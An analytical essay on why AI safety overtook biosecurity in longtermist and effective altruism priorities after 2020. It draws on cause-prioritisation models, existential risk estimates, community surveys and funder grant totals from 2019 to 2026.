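# Why AI Overtook Biosecurity in Longtermist Priorities After 2020

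## What longtermists compare, and how they rank it

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists rank the world's problems largely by how much each one affects that future. Most of them belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Before 2020, the two threats they ranked highest were advanced artificial intelligence and an engineered pandemic, meaning one caused by the deliberate or accidental release of a pathogen that people have modified or designed.

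COVID-19 killed roughly 20 million people, yet in the years that followed, longtermist donors and job-seekers moved towards AI. Longtermists use "biosecurity" to mean work to prevent, detect and withstand catastrophic pandemics, especially engineered ones, which is a much narrower field than public health. AI safety is technical and policy work to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI, whether someone misuses it or its makers lose control of it.

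### The long future and existential risk

The case for longtermism depends on how many generations are still to come. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, roughly calculates that if Earth stays habitable for another 100 million years and each century brings one generation, there will be a million more. People in those generations can't vote or buy anything today, so markets and governments mostly ignore them. A problem that affects all of them could be far bigger than any problem that affects only people alive now.

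Few problems reach that far. The ones that might are existential risks: risks of human extinction, or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. 80,000 Hours illustrates the idea with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of people and one that kills everybody. To someone who counts only the living, total extinction is about 1% worse. To someone who counts descendants it is worse by an enormous margin, because the survivors of the lesser war rebuild. (The example simply stipulates that they do. A reader who doubts it should treat the 99% war as close to existential too.)

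The line is harder to draw for biology. In a 2020 profile of catastrophic biological risks, Gregory Lewis, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, guessed that an event starts to threaten civilisation when it kills around 10% of humanity, and he expected people to dispute that figure. The threshold still has a large effect on the ranking. COVID-19 killed about a quarter of one percent of the world's population, one-fortieth of that threshold. Lewis also excluded antibiotic resistance, even in a worst-case model with 100 million deaths over 35 years, because humanity survived most of its history without antibiotics.

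The same threshold explains why longtermists worry more about engineered pandemics than natural ones. A toll of 10% is at the upper limit of recorded disasters, so a natural outbreak would have to match the worst in history to meet the threshold. An engineered pathogen could in principle be worse, because its designer could combine traits that rarely occur together in nature, such as a long silent incubation, very easy spread and a high fatality rate. 80,000 Hours thinks such a pathogen could kill more than 90% of people. The tools also get cheaper every year, which makes them available to more people. Lewis also links the danger to advances in biotechnology.

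AI reached the list by a different argument. 80,000 Hours asked what might next change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and settled on AI in 2016. That year, a neural network mastered the board game Go sooner than experts had expected. Longtermists call a system with effects on that scale transformative AI, and they call estimates of when it will arrive AI timelines. They worry that people will use such systems to build weapons or seize power, and that nobody will be able to control systems far more capable than their makers. Either could leave humanity alive but permanently stuck in a bad situation, which counts as an existential catastrophe. It is much easier to imagine an AI system or its owner causing that outcome than a virus doing so.

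### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Size alone does not tell a donor where to give. A problem may be huge and hopeless, or huge and already full of money. Holden Karnofsky, who went on to lead the funder Open Philanthropy, devised a three-part test around 2013, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at the Future of Humanity Institute, gave it a quantitative form in late 2014. The EA Forum's reference entry sets out the three factors as ratios:

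| Factor | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Scale (or importance) | good done ÷ % of the problem solved |
| Tractability (or solvability) | % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar |

Multiplying them cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra dollar. Someone choosing a career can replace "extra dollar" with "extra person."

In the neglectedness ratio, an extra $1 million is a 10% increase in resources for a field that has had $10 million and a 0.1% increase for one that has had $1 billion. If the two problems are equally large and equally tractable, the same $1 million does a hundred times more good in the smaller field.

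That conclusion depends on an assumption about how returns diminish. Write *z* for the resources a problem has absorbed so far, *B* for the benefit of solving it and *k* for its tractability, and suppose that progress grows with the logarithm of *z*. The total value of the work is then *kB* ln *z*, up to a constant, and the value of the next dollar is the slope of that curve:

*value of the next dollar = kB / z*

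If spending doubles, the next dollar is worth half as much. Cotton-Barratt derived the same expression by modelling a single research problem of unknown difficulty, in which an extra dollar adds *k/z* to the chance of a solution this year instead of next. He had not set out to reproduce Karnofsky's test, and he took the match as some evidence for it.

In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to expect logarithmic returns. He imagines a field with many separate problems whose difficulties range over several orders of magnitude, with about as many problems at each order. If workers take the easiest first, solving all the problems of one size takes ten times the resources needed for those a tenth as hard, but yields about the same benefit. Each doubling of total resources therefore produces roughly the same amount of progress. He got nearly the same curve when workers choose problems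 perfectly. When they spread effort evenly over every problem, returns fall more slowly. In one of his spreadsheet examples, with 100 problems each 5% harder than the last, going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of resources cut the marginal return by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9.

He warned that the rule is least reliable near the beginning and end of a field, and that it does not fit a field in which one discovery matters far more than all the rest. AI safety in the 2010s was near its beginning, and some of its researchers hoped for one decisive result. So 1/*z* is a sensible but fairly rough default for comparing AI safety with biosecurity. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on the framework, argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight.

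Tractability is the factor people argue about most, and in Cotton-Barratt's model it usually matters least. If there is a probability *p* of success by the time total resources reach some level *y*, then tractability, *k*, is roughly *p* / ln(*y/z*), where *z* is the resources spent so far. Because of the logarithm, if one person thinks a problem needs a hundred times the work done so far and another thinks it needs a million times, their values of *k* differ only by a factor of three for the same *p*. A problem can still rank much lower if *p* is very low, or if there is good reason to think that no solution is possible soon. Someone who believes that nobody can make advanced AI safe, or that no government will act, is making that kind of objection.

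Cotton-Barratt applied the method to nuclear fusion, using annual spending instead of the total to date, which his model allows when there are other funders. If spending is $5 billion a year, success would bring benefits of $1,000 billion a year, and there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches a hundred times its present level, each extra dollar returns about $22.

None of the big funders decides by such a calculation alone. Open Philanthropy's successor, Coefficient Giving (2025), describes importance, neglectedness and tractability as proxies for cost-effectiveness. It says that formal estimates for single grants are less useful for goals like lowering the chance of a bioterrorist catastrophe, and that it relies more on strategic judgement and qualitative comparison for these. Even the formula requires a lot of judgement. Estimating *z* for biosecurity, for instance,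 requires deciding how much ordinary public-health and biodefence spending to count, and Lewis discounted most of it.

Under the formula, growth in AI safety funding after 2020 should, other things equal, have pushed donors back towards biosecurity. As money flows into AI safety, *z* rises there and the next dollar does less. If AI spending quadruples relative to biosecurity spending, *kB* for AI must also quadruple relative to biosecurity to keep the relative value of the next dollar in each field unchanged. If donors kept moving towards AI, either they had come to think it a larger or more tractable problem than before, or they were not basing their decisions on the formula.

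### Who does the ranking

A few organisations made most of the decisions. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest longtermist funder. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It also gives heavily to global health and farm-animal welfare, so its total giving is a poor guide to its longtermist priorities. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds in which panels of recommenders evaluate applicants. Most of the money for these grants comes from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

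The Long-Term Future Fund pooled donations and made small, early grants from 2017 until its managers closed it in August 2026. EA Funds counts more than 820 of these grants. 80,000 Hours influences people's careers more than funding, through its articles, podcast, job board and one-to-one advice. The FTX Future Fund launched in February 2022 as part of a foundation. Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M* reported that the foundation drew mainly on the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* listed both safe AI and catastrophic biological risk among its interests. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022.

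### What "priority" and "overtaking" mean

Calling AI a higher priority than biosecurity can mean that organisations rank it higher, that donors give it more money, or that more people work on it. One of these can change without the others, and 80,000 Hours is the clearest example. It has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so its ranking does not show how sharply its work shifted nine years later. Its *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced that it would put its proactive effort into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn the range of tasks a human can, and would do little or no research into careers in unrelated areas. It acknowledged that those areas would become more neglected as a result. Biosecurity stayed within its scope where it overlaps with AI.

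The Long-Term Future Fund's grantmaking also shifted toward AI. Its remit stayed broadly longtermist until it closed, but its managers concede in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that it had mostly funded work on AI risk in its last few years. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a formal focus on AI, and EA Funds says it will for now support biosecurity only where it intersects with AI.

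Such gaps can arise for ordinary reasons. Publishing a ranking doesn't commit any money or staff. Funding depends on a few donors and can shift within a year, whereas people need time to train and then tend to stay in their field. A funder may also rank AI first and still give more to biosecurity in a year when few AI organisations can use a large grant. Evidence about one measure is therefore weak evidence about the others, and anyone who claims that AI "won" should specify the measure.

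"Overtaking" is ambiguous too. It could mean that biosecurity shrank, with less money and fewer people, or that it held steady or grew while AI grew faster. Suppose each field starts with $30 million a year, and a few years later biosecurity has $60 million and AI has $240 million. Biosecurity's budget has doubled, but its share of the total has dropped from half to a fifth. Explaining a decline means looking for donors who left or projects that failed, while explaining slow growth means looking for whatever held biosecurity back or drew new money elsewhere. The word also hardly fits 80,000 Hours' stated ranking, since AI already led its list four years before the pandemic.

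### What COVID-19 was supposed to change

The COVID-19 pandemic seemed to be the strongest argument for biosecurity there would ever be. 80,000 Hours had been writing about catastrophic pandemics since 2014, arguing that major ones arise every few decades and that the world was doing little to prepare. The one that began in 2020 did more than $10 trillion of economic damage. Every voter, official and donor had now lived through a danger that had once sounded speculative, while catastrophe from AI was still hypothetical.

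The three factors give this expectation some support. COVID-19 killed perhaps one in a hundred of those it infected, so people could picture what a disease ten times deadlier would do, which might raise estimates of scale. Tractability might rise too, since officials who had run out of masks had a reason to stockpile better ones, and the quick success of mRNA vaccines showed that a response could work. Monitoring sewage for new pathogens and cleaning indoor air with ultraviolet light became easier to propose. The crisis might also bring in recruits.

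Neglectedness, however, could lower biosecurity's priority. If governments responded with large budgets, *z* would rise, a philanthropist's next dollar would do less, and a longtermist might reasonably leave the field to governments. COVID-19 was also far below Lewis's threshold and taught little about how likely anyone is to design and release something worse, so a longtermist who already took engineered pandemics seriously in 2019 had little reason to update. The pandemic was most persuasive to people outside the community.

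Any explanation of the turn to AI has to account for a change. Biosecurity researchers withheld some of their ideas in 2015 as well as in 2022, because true information can help an attacker, a danger they call an information hazard. EA drew many of its members from computing and mathematics both before and after the pandemic. Facts like these may explain why AI already ranked high, but they can explain a shift only in combination with something that changed. For example, if a wave of new money arrives, a field that can publish its list of open problems may absorb it faster than one that cannot, so secrecy that had made little difference for years begins to matter. Factors that did change must have come before the decisions they are meant to explain. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so ChatGPT cannot explain a grant made in 2021.

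## Where AI and engineered pandemics stood before 2020

AI already ranked above biosecurity by some measures when the pandemic began, but not by others. 80,000 Hours, for example, had ranked AI first since 2016.

### Estimates of the risk

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute held a conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks, and participants filled in an informal questionnaire about the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the median answers:

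| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

AI ranks above engineered pandemics only in the last column, extinction. Participants thought an engineered pandemic was three times as likely as AI to kill a million people, and twice as likely to kill a billion. But they seem to have expected any AI disaster that killed a billion people to kill everyone, and only about one in five engineered pandemics of that size to do so. (These are ratios of medians, so perhaps no participant believed exactly that.) Based on these answers, someone who wanted to prevent deaths in the coming decades would have worked on pandemics, while a longtermist would have worked on AI.

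AI shared first place with weapons built with molecular nanotechnology. Participants gave each a 5% chance of causing extinction, and gave war of all kinds 4%. Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating the results with caution, partly because they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. In their advice for policymakers, participants showed much interest in defences against the misuse of biotechnology. On emerging technologies such as AI, some wanted no funding, while others wanted crash programmes to make sure the right people developed them first.

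The best-known later estimates are from *The Precipice*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. The book came out in March 2020, so he must have settled on his numbers before COVID-19 had spread far. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 10 from "unaligned" AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. His total for all causes was 1 in 6.

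In *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord explained where some of his estimates came from. He got the AI figure by multiplying two guesses, a 50% chance that someone builds something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. He based his estimate of natural risks on history. Humans have been around for some 2,000 centuries, and if the risk of extinction had been 1% in each of them, the odds of surviving this long would be about two in a billion, so the natural risk must be far lower than 1% a century. That argument doesn't apply to engineered pandemics, since nobody could make one until recently. A weapons designer might also favour a virus because it kills its hosts, which natural selection doesn't do. Ord attributed little of his 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics to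 laboratories that make pathogens more dangerous for research, because an escaped strain would probably be only somewhat worse than its wild relatives. He worried more about state weapons programmes and about cults that want to kill everybody, though the cults have much less money.

Ord's estimates made the risk from unaligned AI three times the risk from engineered pandemics, but he warned that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower." If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the AI risk could be 27 times the pandemic risk, or only a third of it. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a 2020 essay, a researcher working with the group Convergence Analysis thought even this margin of error too narrow. The researcher also pointed out that Ord never quite defined "unaligned AI." If he meant only systems that seize control from people, his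 1 in 10 leaves out the danger from people misusing obedient systems. A harsher critic argues in *Critical review of The Precipice* that Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics are both much too high. That would weaken the case for working on either, but it would change their order only if the AI figure is more inflated than the pandemic figure.

The ratio was similar in the 2008 survey, at 5 to 2. This suggests that people in these circles had considered AI the larger existential risk, by a factor of two or three, for more than a decade before the pandemic. The survey doesn't independently confirm Ord's estimates, however, because he worked at the institute that ran it and its question covered only extinction.

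### Money and people in 2019

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, made the fullest estimate of what EA was actually spending. He worked out most of the numbers in early 2020 and published them the following year, in 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in EA allocated across issues?*

| 2019 estimate | AI | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | $40 million | $41 million |
| Share of the most engaged members working on it | 18% | 4% |
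| Approximate number of people | 430 | 96 |
| Funding plus labour, at $100,000 per person | $83 million | $51 million |

Each field received about a tenth of EA's $416 million, while global health received 44%. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy. Todd averaged its grants over 2017 to 2019 because it often paid three or more years of support at once, so a single large grant could distort one year's total. For all other donors to longtermist work and to building the movement, he guessed $30 million a year from a rough tally of the medium-sized donors he knew about, and divided it among causes by impression. He counted only money given as part of EA, since otherwise he might have had to include billions of dollars of ordinary spending on things like pandemic prevention. He called the results "extremely rough" and had not checked them with the people involved, so a gap of $1 million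 is too small to be meaningful.

The figures for people come from the 2019 EA Survey, in which respondents rated their own engagement from 1 to 5. A 5 meant heavy involvement, such as leading a local group or working at an EA organisation. Respondents could list several causes they worked on, so Todd rescaled the answers to add up to 100%. He then applied the percentages to an estimated 2,300 people. (He later admitted that 2,300 was his estimate for people at level 4 or 5, not level 5 alone, but he had found the two groups' answers very similar.)

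The 4% for biosecurity represents only about 18 of the roughly 450 respondents who rated themselves a 5, compared with about 81 for AI. It also leaves out people who worked on EA-funded biosecurity projects but didn't consider themselves part of EA. That may be one reason biosecurity had about $430,000 per person in Todd's table, while AI had about $93,000. Still, a few missing answers can't account for the difference in the number of people.

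The parity in funding depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy. In December 2020, a commenter went through the Long-Term Future Fund's grants and found five for pandemic work, totaling $114,000. AI had received about 19 times as much, or roughly $2.2 million. By then COVID-19 had been spreading for most of a year, and the fund named pandemics alongside AI as a main concern on its web page. The fund attributed the gap to receiving few applications for pandemic work.

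Even at Open Philanthropy, whether the two fields received equal funding depends on how one counts. A comparison of the two funders around that time estimated that Open Philanthropy spent about $1.50 on AI for every dollar on biosecurity, which is much closer than 19 to 1 but not Todd's even split. The two fields probably received similar amounts of money before the pandemic, but one large funder could change that by shifting its priorities.

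### What members and leaders wanted

Past spending may lag behind what donors wanted to fund. In Rethink Charity's 2019 EA Survey, 2,513 self-identified effective altruists rated each cause on a five-point scale from no resources to top priority. AI risk had the third-highest average rating, behind global poverty and research into which causes matter most. Climate change was fourth and biosecurity fifth.

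Biosecurity was not far behind, and at least 44% of respondents rated it at or near the top. But few put it first. Rethink Priorities, the research group that analyses the survey, puts its support as a top cause at 4% in both 2018 and 2019, and 6% in 2020. People who think well of a cause but rank others above it are unlikely to make it their career.

Biosecurity's supporters were also less uniformly longtermist than AI risk's. When Rethink Charity made respondents choose a single broad area, 41% picked the long-term future, more than picked global poverty. Of those who had called AI risk a top priority, 85% picked the long-term future, compared with only 55% of those who had called biosecurity one. Perhaps many of the other biosecurity supporters cared about pandemics for the sake of people alive now.

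The movement's senior staff had a clearer preference for AI. In the summer of 2019, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs EA conferences and supports local groups, surveyed the people invited to its annual Leaders Forum. It asked roughly what percentage of EA's money and people should go to each cause over the next five years. The average answer was nearly 30% for AI and about 9% for biosecurity.

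Of the 56 people who received the survey, 33 answered, including six from Open Philanthropy, four from the Future of Humanity Institute and three from 80,000 Hours. Critics complained that hardly anyone from global poverty organisations was on the invitation list. The Centre's director conceded that staff members' networks had probably skewed the invitations, and that "Leaders Forum" was probably the wrong name for the event.

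Todd defended the results in *New data suggests the 'leaders'' priorities represent the core of the community* (2020). The forum's respondents wanted 54% of resources to go to longtermist causes, and 48% of the survey respondents with an engagement level of 5 named a longtermist cause as their top one. Todd noted that these were different questions, but the answers were close. Several readers objected that the leaders might resemble the core only because people who disliked longtermism had been driven out. Todd agreed that this might be a factor, but said the problem would then be that people left because the core favoured unusual causes, not that the leaders failed to represent the core. Another commenter knew many more people who had come round to longtermism than people who had quit over it. The dispute matters more for global health than for the comparison here, since people who left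 over longtermism were unlikely to have championed either AI safety or work on engineered pandemics.

The 2020 version of the event, renamed the Coordination Forum, had a narrower purpose and a higher concentration of staff from longtermist organisations. Its organisers never officially released the survey results, but 80,000 Hours published a summary beside Todd's guess at how EA was then using its money and labour:

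| Cause | Ideal share | Estimated actual share |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 28% | 13% |
| Biosecurity | 9% | 8% |
| Global poverty | 9% | 30% |

These respondents wanted AI's share to more than double and biosecurity's to stay about the same. Global poverty's share would shrink, though Todd hoped to achieve this by expanding other fields rather than by cutting aid to the poor. The answers in 2019 had been much the same, so the wish to expand AI work predated COVID-19, and the pandemic did little to change it. Some of the later growth in AI funding may therefore reflect a preference donors already had. That would explain the growth without any new argument against biosecurity, but not its timing.

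### Did AI already have too much?

Before the pandemic, AI ranked above biosecurity in stated priorities and had a much larger lead in the number of people working on it, while funding for the two was roughly equal. Some people in biosecurity thought AI's share was already too large. One of them compared Todd's percentages with Ord's risk estimates and argued that, because AI had 4.5 times as many people but posed only three times the risk, more people should move into biosecurity, especially while COVID-19 made pandemic preparedness easier to promote.

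If returns are logarithmic and both fields are equally tractable, an extra unit of resources does equal good in either field when resources are split in proportion to the risks. By Ord's estimates, the risk from AI is three times the risk from engineered pandemics, so the split would be three to one, which is about the ratio the leaders wanted. At 4.5 to 1, the next person would do more good in biosecurity.

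For money, the same rule gives the opposite answer. With spending at one to one, the next dollar would do about three times as much good in AI. AI had only 1.6 times the resources of biosecurity when money and labour are combined and a year of work is valued at $100,000. A reader of Todd's article thought $400,000 was more realistic, which raises the ratio to about 2.7. The ratio reaches three when a year of work is valued at around $585,000. Counting government spending on pandemics further strengthens the case for giving the next dollar to AI.

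The case from headcount is also fragile. Nine more biosecurity workers among those 450 highly engaged respondents would have brought the ratio down to three to one, a difference well within Ord's own margin of error. But an advocate of biosecurity could fairly reply to the combined figures that money and people aren't interchangeable. A field with $41 million and fewer than a hundred committed people can't simply hire experienced researchers, so each new one may be worth much more than a salary. These numbers gave people choosing a career in 2019 a reason to lean towards biosecurity and donors a reason to lean towards AI.

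## How far the gap widened between 2020 and 2026

Before the pandemic, EA donors gave about the same amount to AI and biosecurity. By 2024, Coefficient Giving was committing more than five times as much to AI as to biosecurity. Opinions changed much less. Members of the movement rated biosecurity almost as highly as AI in 2022, then moved back towards AI. Leaders wanted three or four times as much for AI as for biosecurity throughout.

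### Members' ratings

Rethink Priorities used the same five-point scale in its EA Surveys of 2020, 2022 and 2024. Respondents rated a cause 1 if they thought it should get no resources, 2 if it should get some but wasn't a priority, 3 if it deserved significant resources, 4 if it should be a near-top priority and 5 if it should be the top priority. People chose whether to take part, so each survey covered a somewhat different group.

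In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, global poverty had the highest average rating. AI risk came next, together with research into which causes matter most. Biosecurity was rated lower, about the same as climate change.

Biosecurity then nearly caught up with AI. About 3,000 people rated the causes in November and December 2022. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, compared the ratings and found that about as many people rated biosecurity above AI as rated it below. Half of respondents called biosecurity a near-top priority, although far fewer chose it as the top priority than chose AI or global poverty.

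Both causes had gained since 2020, biosecurity sharply and AI more steadily. Elsey and Moss thought COVID-19 might explain biosecurity's gain but couldn't be sure, because several other causes had gained too. Highly engaged members, who tend to rate AI higher than other members do, also grew from 44% of the sample in 2019 to 55% in 2022. This shift can't be the whole explanation, since both causes gained among less engaged members as well. ChatGPT can't explain much of AI's gain either, because OpenAI released it while the survey was under way.

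By 2024, AI was clearly ahead of biosecurity again. Ballan summarised that year's survey of about 1,850 people for Rethink Priorities in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* AI had drawn level with global health at the top, while biosecurity's average had fallen since 2022.

| Rating in 2024 | AI risks | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| The top priority | 35% | 15% |
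| A near-top priority | about 35% | 47% |
| Either of these | about 70% | 62% |

The average ratings were still close. AI's was just under 4, and biosecurity's was at most about 3.8, assuming everyone who rated it below the top two levels gave it a 3. The gap in top ratings was much larger. More than twice as many members gave the highest rating to AI as to biosecurity, though most still thought biosecurity should be at or near the top.

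Rethink Priorities' accounts of the trend don't quite agree. Ballan writes that ratings for most causes peaked around 2020, whereas Elsey and Moss describe large rises for biosecurity and nuclear security between 2020 and 2022. Most likely, Ballan's date is a mistake. The analysis of the 2024 survey lists the war in Ukraine among the probable causes of the peak, and Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022, too late to affect a survey taken in 2020 but before the one taken in late 2022. The discrepancy matters little for biosecurity, because the 2024 analysis also shows its rating falling after 2022.

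In a supplementary survey in December 2023 and January 2024, about 600 members also said how they would divide EA's resources. On average, they gave 23% to AI and 16% to all other existential risks combined, including engineered pandemics.

### Leaders' preferences

Later surveys of leaders took place at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of people who work on building and funding the EA community. In August 2023, 41 of the 45 people invited to take the survey responded. In 2024, 25 attendees took part in Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*. Both groups said how EA should divide its resources over the next five years, a question similar to the one leaders answered in 2019 and 2020.

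| Average preferred share | AI | Biosecurity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | nearly 30% | about 9% | about 3 |
| 2020 | 28% | 9% | 3.1 |
| 2023 | 47% | 12% | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 27% | 8% | 3.3 |

The rise in leaders' support for AI in 2023 and the fall in 2024 may not reflect changes in their views, because the questions were different. In 2023 the organisers asked what EA's work should be "in service of" and offered six broad goals, so a student group that recruits AI safety researchers could count as AI work. In 2024 respondents divided money among a longer list that included community building, which received 10%. The organisers had also chosen the 2024 attendees with EA's branding and funding decisions in mind. There were only 25 people, and their answers for AI ranged from about 5% to 45%, so inviting a few different people could have changed the average a lot.

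The ratio of AI to biosecurity is a better guide than either cause's share, because a longer list of options lowers both shares. The ratio stayed between three and four for five years. Even if all the community-building money in the 2024 answers went to AI, it would be only 4.5. Leaders wanted AI to get about three times as much as biosecurity when actual funding for the two was equal, and they wanted roughly the same ratio after ChatGPT.

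### The largest funder's commitments

The best figures for 2024 to 2026 come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $30 million to biosecurity in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million partway through 2026. It attributes the urgency of its AI work mainly to shorter timelines and a possible wave of new donors.

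Figures for the earlier years have to be partly reconstructed from published grants. For AI, *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a 2022 analysis, fitted a straight line to the yearly totals from 2015 to 2021. The line rises by $9.3 million a year, in 2020 dollars, and implies a forecast of $105 million for 2025. Removing the assumed inflation of 1.75% a year and working backwards gives trend values of about $50 million for 2020 and $59 million for 2021, though the trend explained only 42% of the variation in the actual totals. Open Philanthropy's published AI grants for 2022 come to about $72 million, and an outside tally for 2023 found about $46 million.

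Biosecurity giving is harder to reconstruct, but a running total allows a rough estimate. In May 2024, Open Philanthropy put its biosecurity giving to date at more than $200 million. Benjamin Todd estimated that all EA donors together gave $41 million a year from 2017 to 2019, so if he was right, Open Philanthropy gave at most about $120 million in those three years. That leaves around $80 million for January 2020 to May 2024, or $18 million a year. The average would be a few million higher if other donors gave part of the $41 million, and a bit lower if some of the $200 million dates from before 2017. About $20 million a year is a fair guess.

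| Year | AI | Biosecurity | AI dollars per biosecurity dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–19 average, all EA donors | $40 million | $41 million | 1.0 |
| 2020 | about $50 million | about $20 million | about 2.5 |
| 2021 | about $59 million | about $20 million | about 3 |
| 2022 | about $72 million | about $20 million | about 3.6 |
| 2023 | about $46 million | about $20 million | about 2.3 |
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 5.6 |
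| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 5.4 |
| 2026 | over $1 billion, projected for the full year | over $150 million so far | about 4.4 to 6.7 |

The biosecurity figures for 2020 to 2023 all use the same average, so the ratios for those years show only the general level. Actual giving was uneven. One review of grants from roughly the first half of 2022 found $14.4 million for biosecurity, of which $10 million was for other organisations to pass on.

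The 2026 figure for AI, $1 billion, covers a full year of commitments, while the $150 million for biosecurity covers only part of the year. The ratio between them is 6.7. Coefficient Giving published the figures after the end of August. If the $150 million covers eight months, the same pace would bring biosecurity to $225 million by the end of December and lower the ratio to 4.4.

The grant figures also show commitments rather than yearly spending. In 2026, Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new AI alignment research organisation. Coefficient Giving's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Together these grants come to almost $300 million, much of which the recipients will spend after 2026.

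### Why the counts disagree

AI funding rose from $46 million in 2023 to $168 million in 2024, partly because what the totals include changed. In January 2025, an outside analyst added up Open Philanthropy's grants and got $63.6 million for AI safety in 2024. An earlier projection was $80 million. Coefficient Giving's own total of $168 million is more than twice either figure.

One reason is that the figures differ in scope. Coefficient Giving counts "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding," and fieldbuilding includes programmes that train and recruit people, whereas the outside analyst was mainly trying to measure research on risks from advanced AI. Coefficient Giving's description doesn't mention AI policy, so its total may leave out some policy grants. Open Philanthropy used to label grants for building the longtermist part of the EA community separately, and its published grants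 under that label in 2022 also come to about $72 million. Adding them to the AI grants doubles the 2022 total to around $145 million, not far below the 2024 figure.

That would overstate AI funding, since some of the community-building money paid for general EA work, and some of the people it recruited may have gone into biosecurity. But the trend depends heavily on the definition. On the narrow count, AI received less in 2024 than in 2022. If fieldbuilding belongs in the total, AI's lead over biosecurity was probably already large in 2022, and the table makes the increase in 2024 look more sudden than it was.

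Published grant records also omit a lot of money, because Open Philanthropy often published grants months after making them and never published some. Rubens (2025) first concluded in *Historical EA funding data* that EA grantmaking had declined steadily since 2022. Readers then pointed him to other funders and to unpublished grants. One thought that as much as half of Open Philanthropy's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks might be missing from its database. Rubens added the new data and withdrew the conclusion.

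The lag in publishing grants is easy to see in biosecurity. Coefficient Giving's running total for *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* was a little over $260 million in June 2026, about $60 million more than in May 2024. Judging by that increase, biosecurity was still getting about $30 million a year. But its funding had more than doubled, with $65 million committed in 2025 alone. The same lag could make the estimate of $20 million a year for 2020 to 2023 too low, although by May 2024 Open Philanthropy had had time to publish most of its grants from the start of that period.

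Grant labels also make AI funding harder to measure. In 2022, the downloadable version of Open Philanthropy's database gave each grant only one label, and for most AI grants that label was "Longtermism." As a result, the download showed only three AI grants, while the website listed 107. A reader of Maule's *Historical EA funding data* (2022), the dataset that Rubens later updated, used the download and concluded that Open Philanthropy had given AI $1.8 million so far that year. Maule replied that a single grant in March had been worth more than $13 million.

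### When the ratio changed

Before 2024, biosecurity's share fell mainly because its own funding shrank. If the estimates are about right, average AI funding rose by some 40% between 2017–19 and 2020–23 while biosecurity funding halved, raising the ratio of AI to biosecurity funding from one to nearly three. Biosecurity funding fell during and just after the worst pandemic in a century.

The decline may have been smaller than that, because Todd's figures include every EA donor and the later ones include only Open Philanthropy. The FTX Future Fund briefly made up some of the difference, with about $30 million for biosecurity in the first half of 2022. In a quick breakdown of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants, Rubens found that AI funding had grown while funding for other areas had stayed near its level of the previous five years or so, which suggests that biosecurity funding levelled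 off rather than fell sharply. Still, the $30 million that Coefficient Giving committed to biosecurity in 2024 was less than Todd's estimate for 2019, even before adjusting for inflation.

Both fields grew fast after 2024. In 2025, AI commitments rose to 2.1 times their 2024 level and biosecurity commitments to 2.2 times theirs. When Coefficient Giving published its 2026 figures, biosecurity commitments for that year had already reached five times the 2024 total, and AI commitments were on course to reach six times theirs.

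The gap between AI and biosecurity funding widened from $138 million in 2024 to $286 million in 2025 and probably more than $750 million in 2026, mostly because AI started from a larger base. Fivefold growth would add $120 million to biosecurity's $30 million but $672 million to AI's $168 million. An explanation of the shift therefore has to account for weak biosecurity funding in the early 2020s as well as the rapid growth in AI. A loss of interest in biosecurity among longtermist funders might explain the years before 2024, but it fits 2025 and 2026 poorly.

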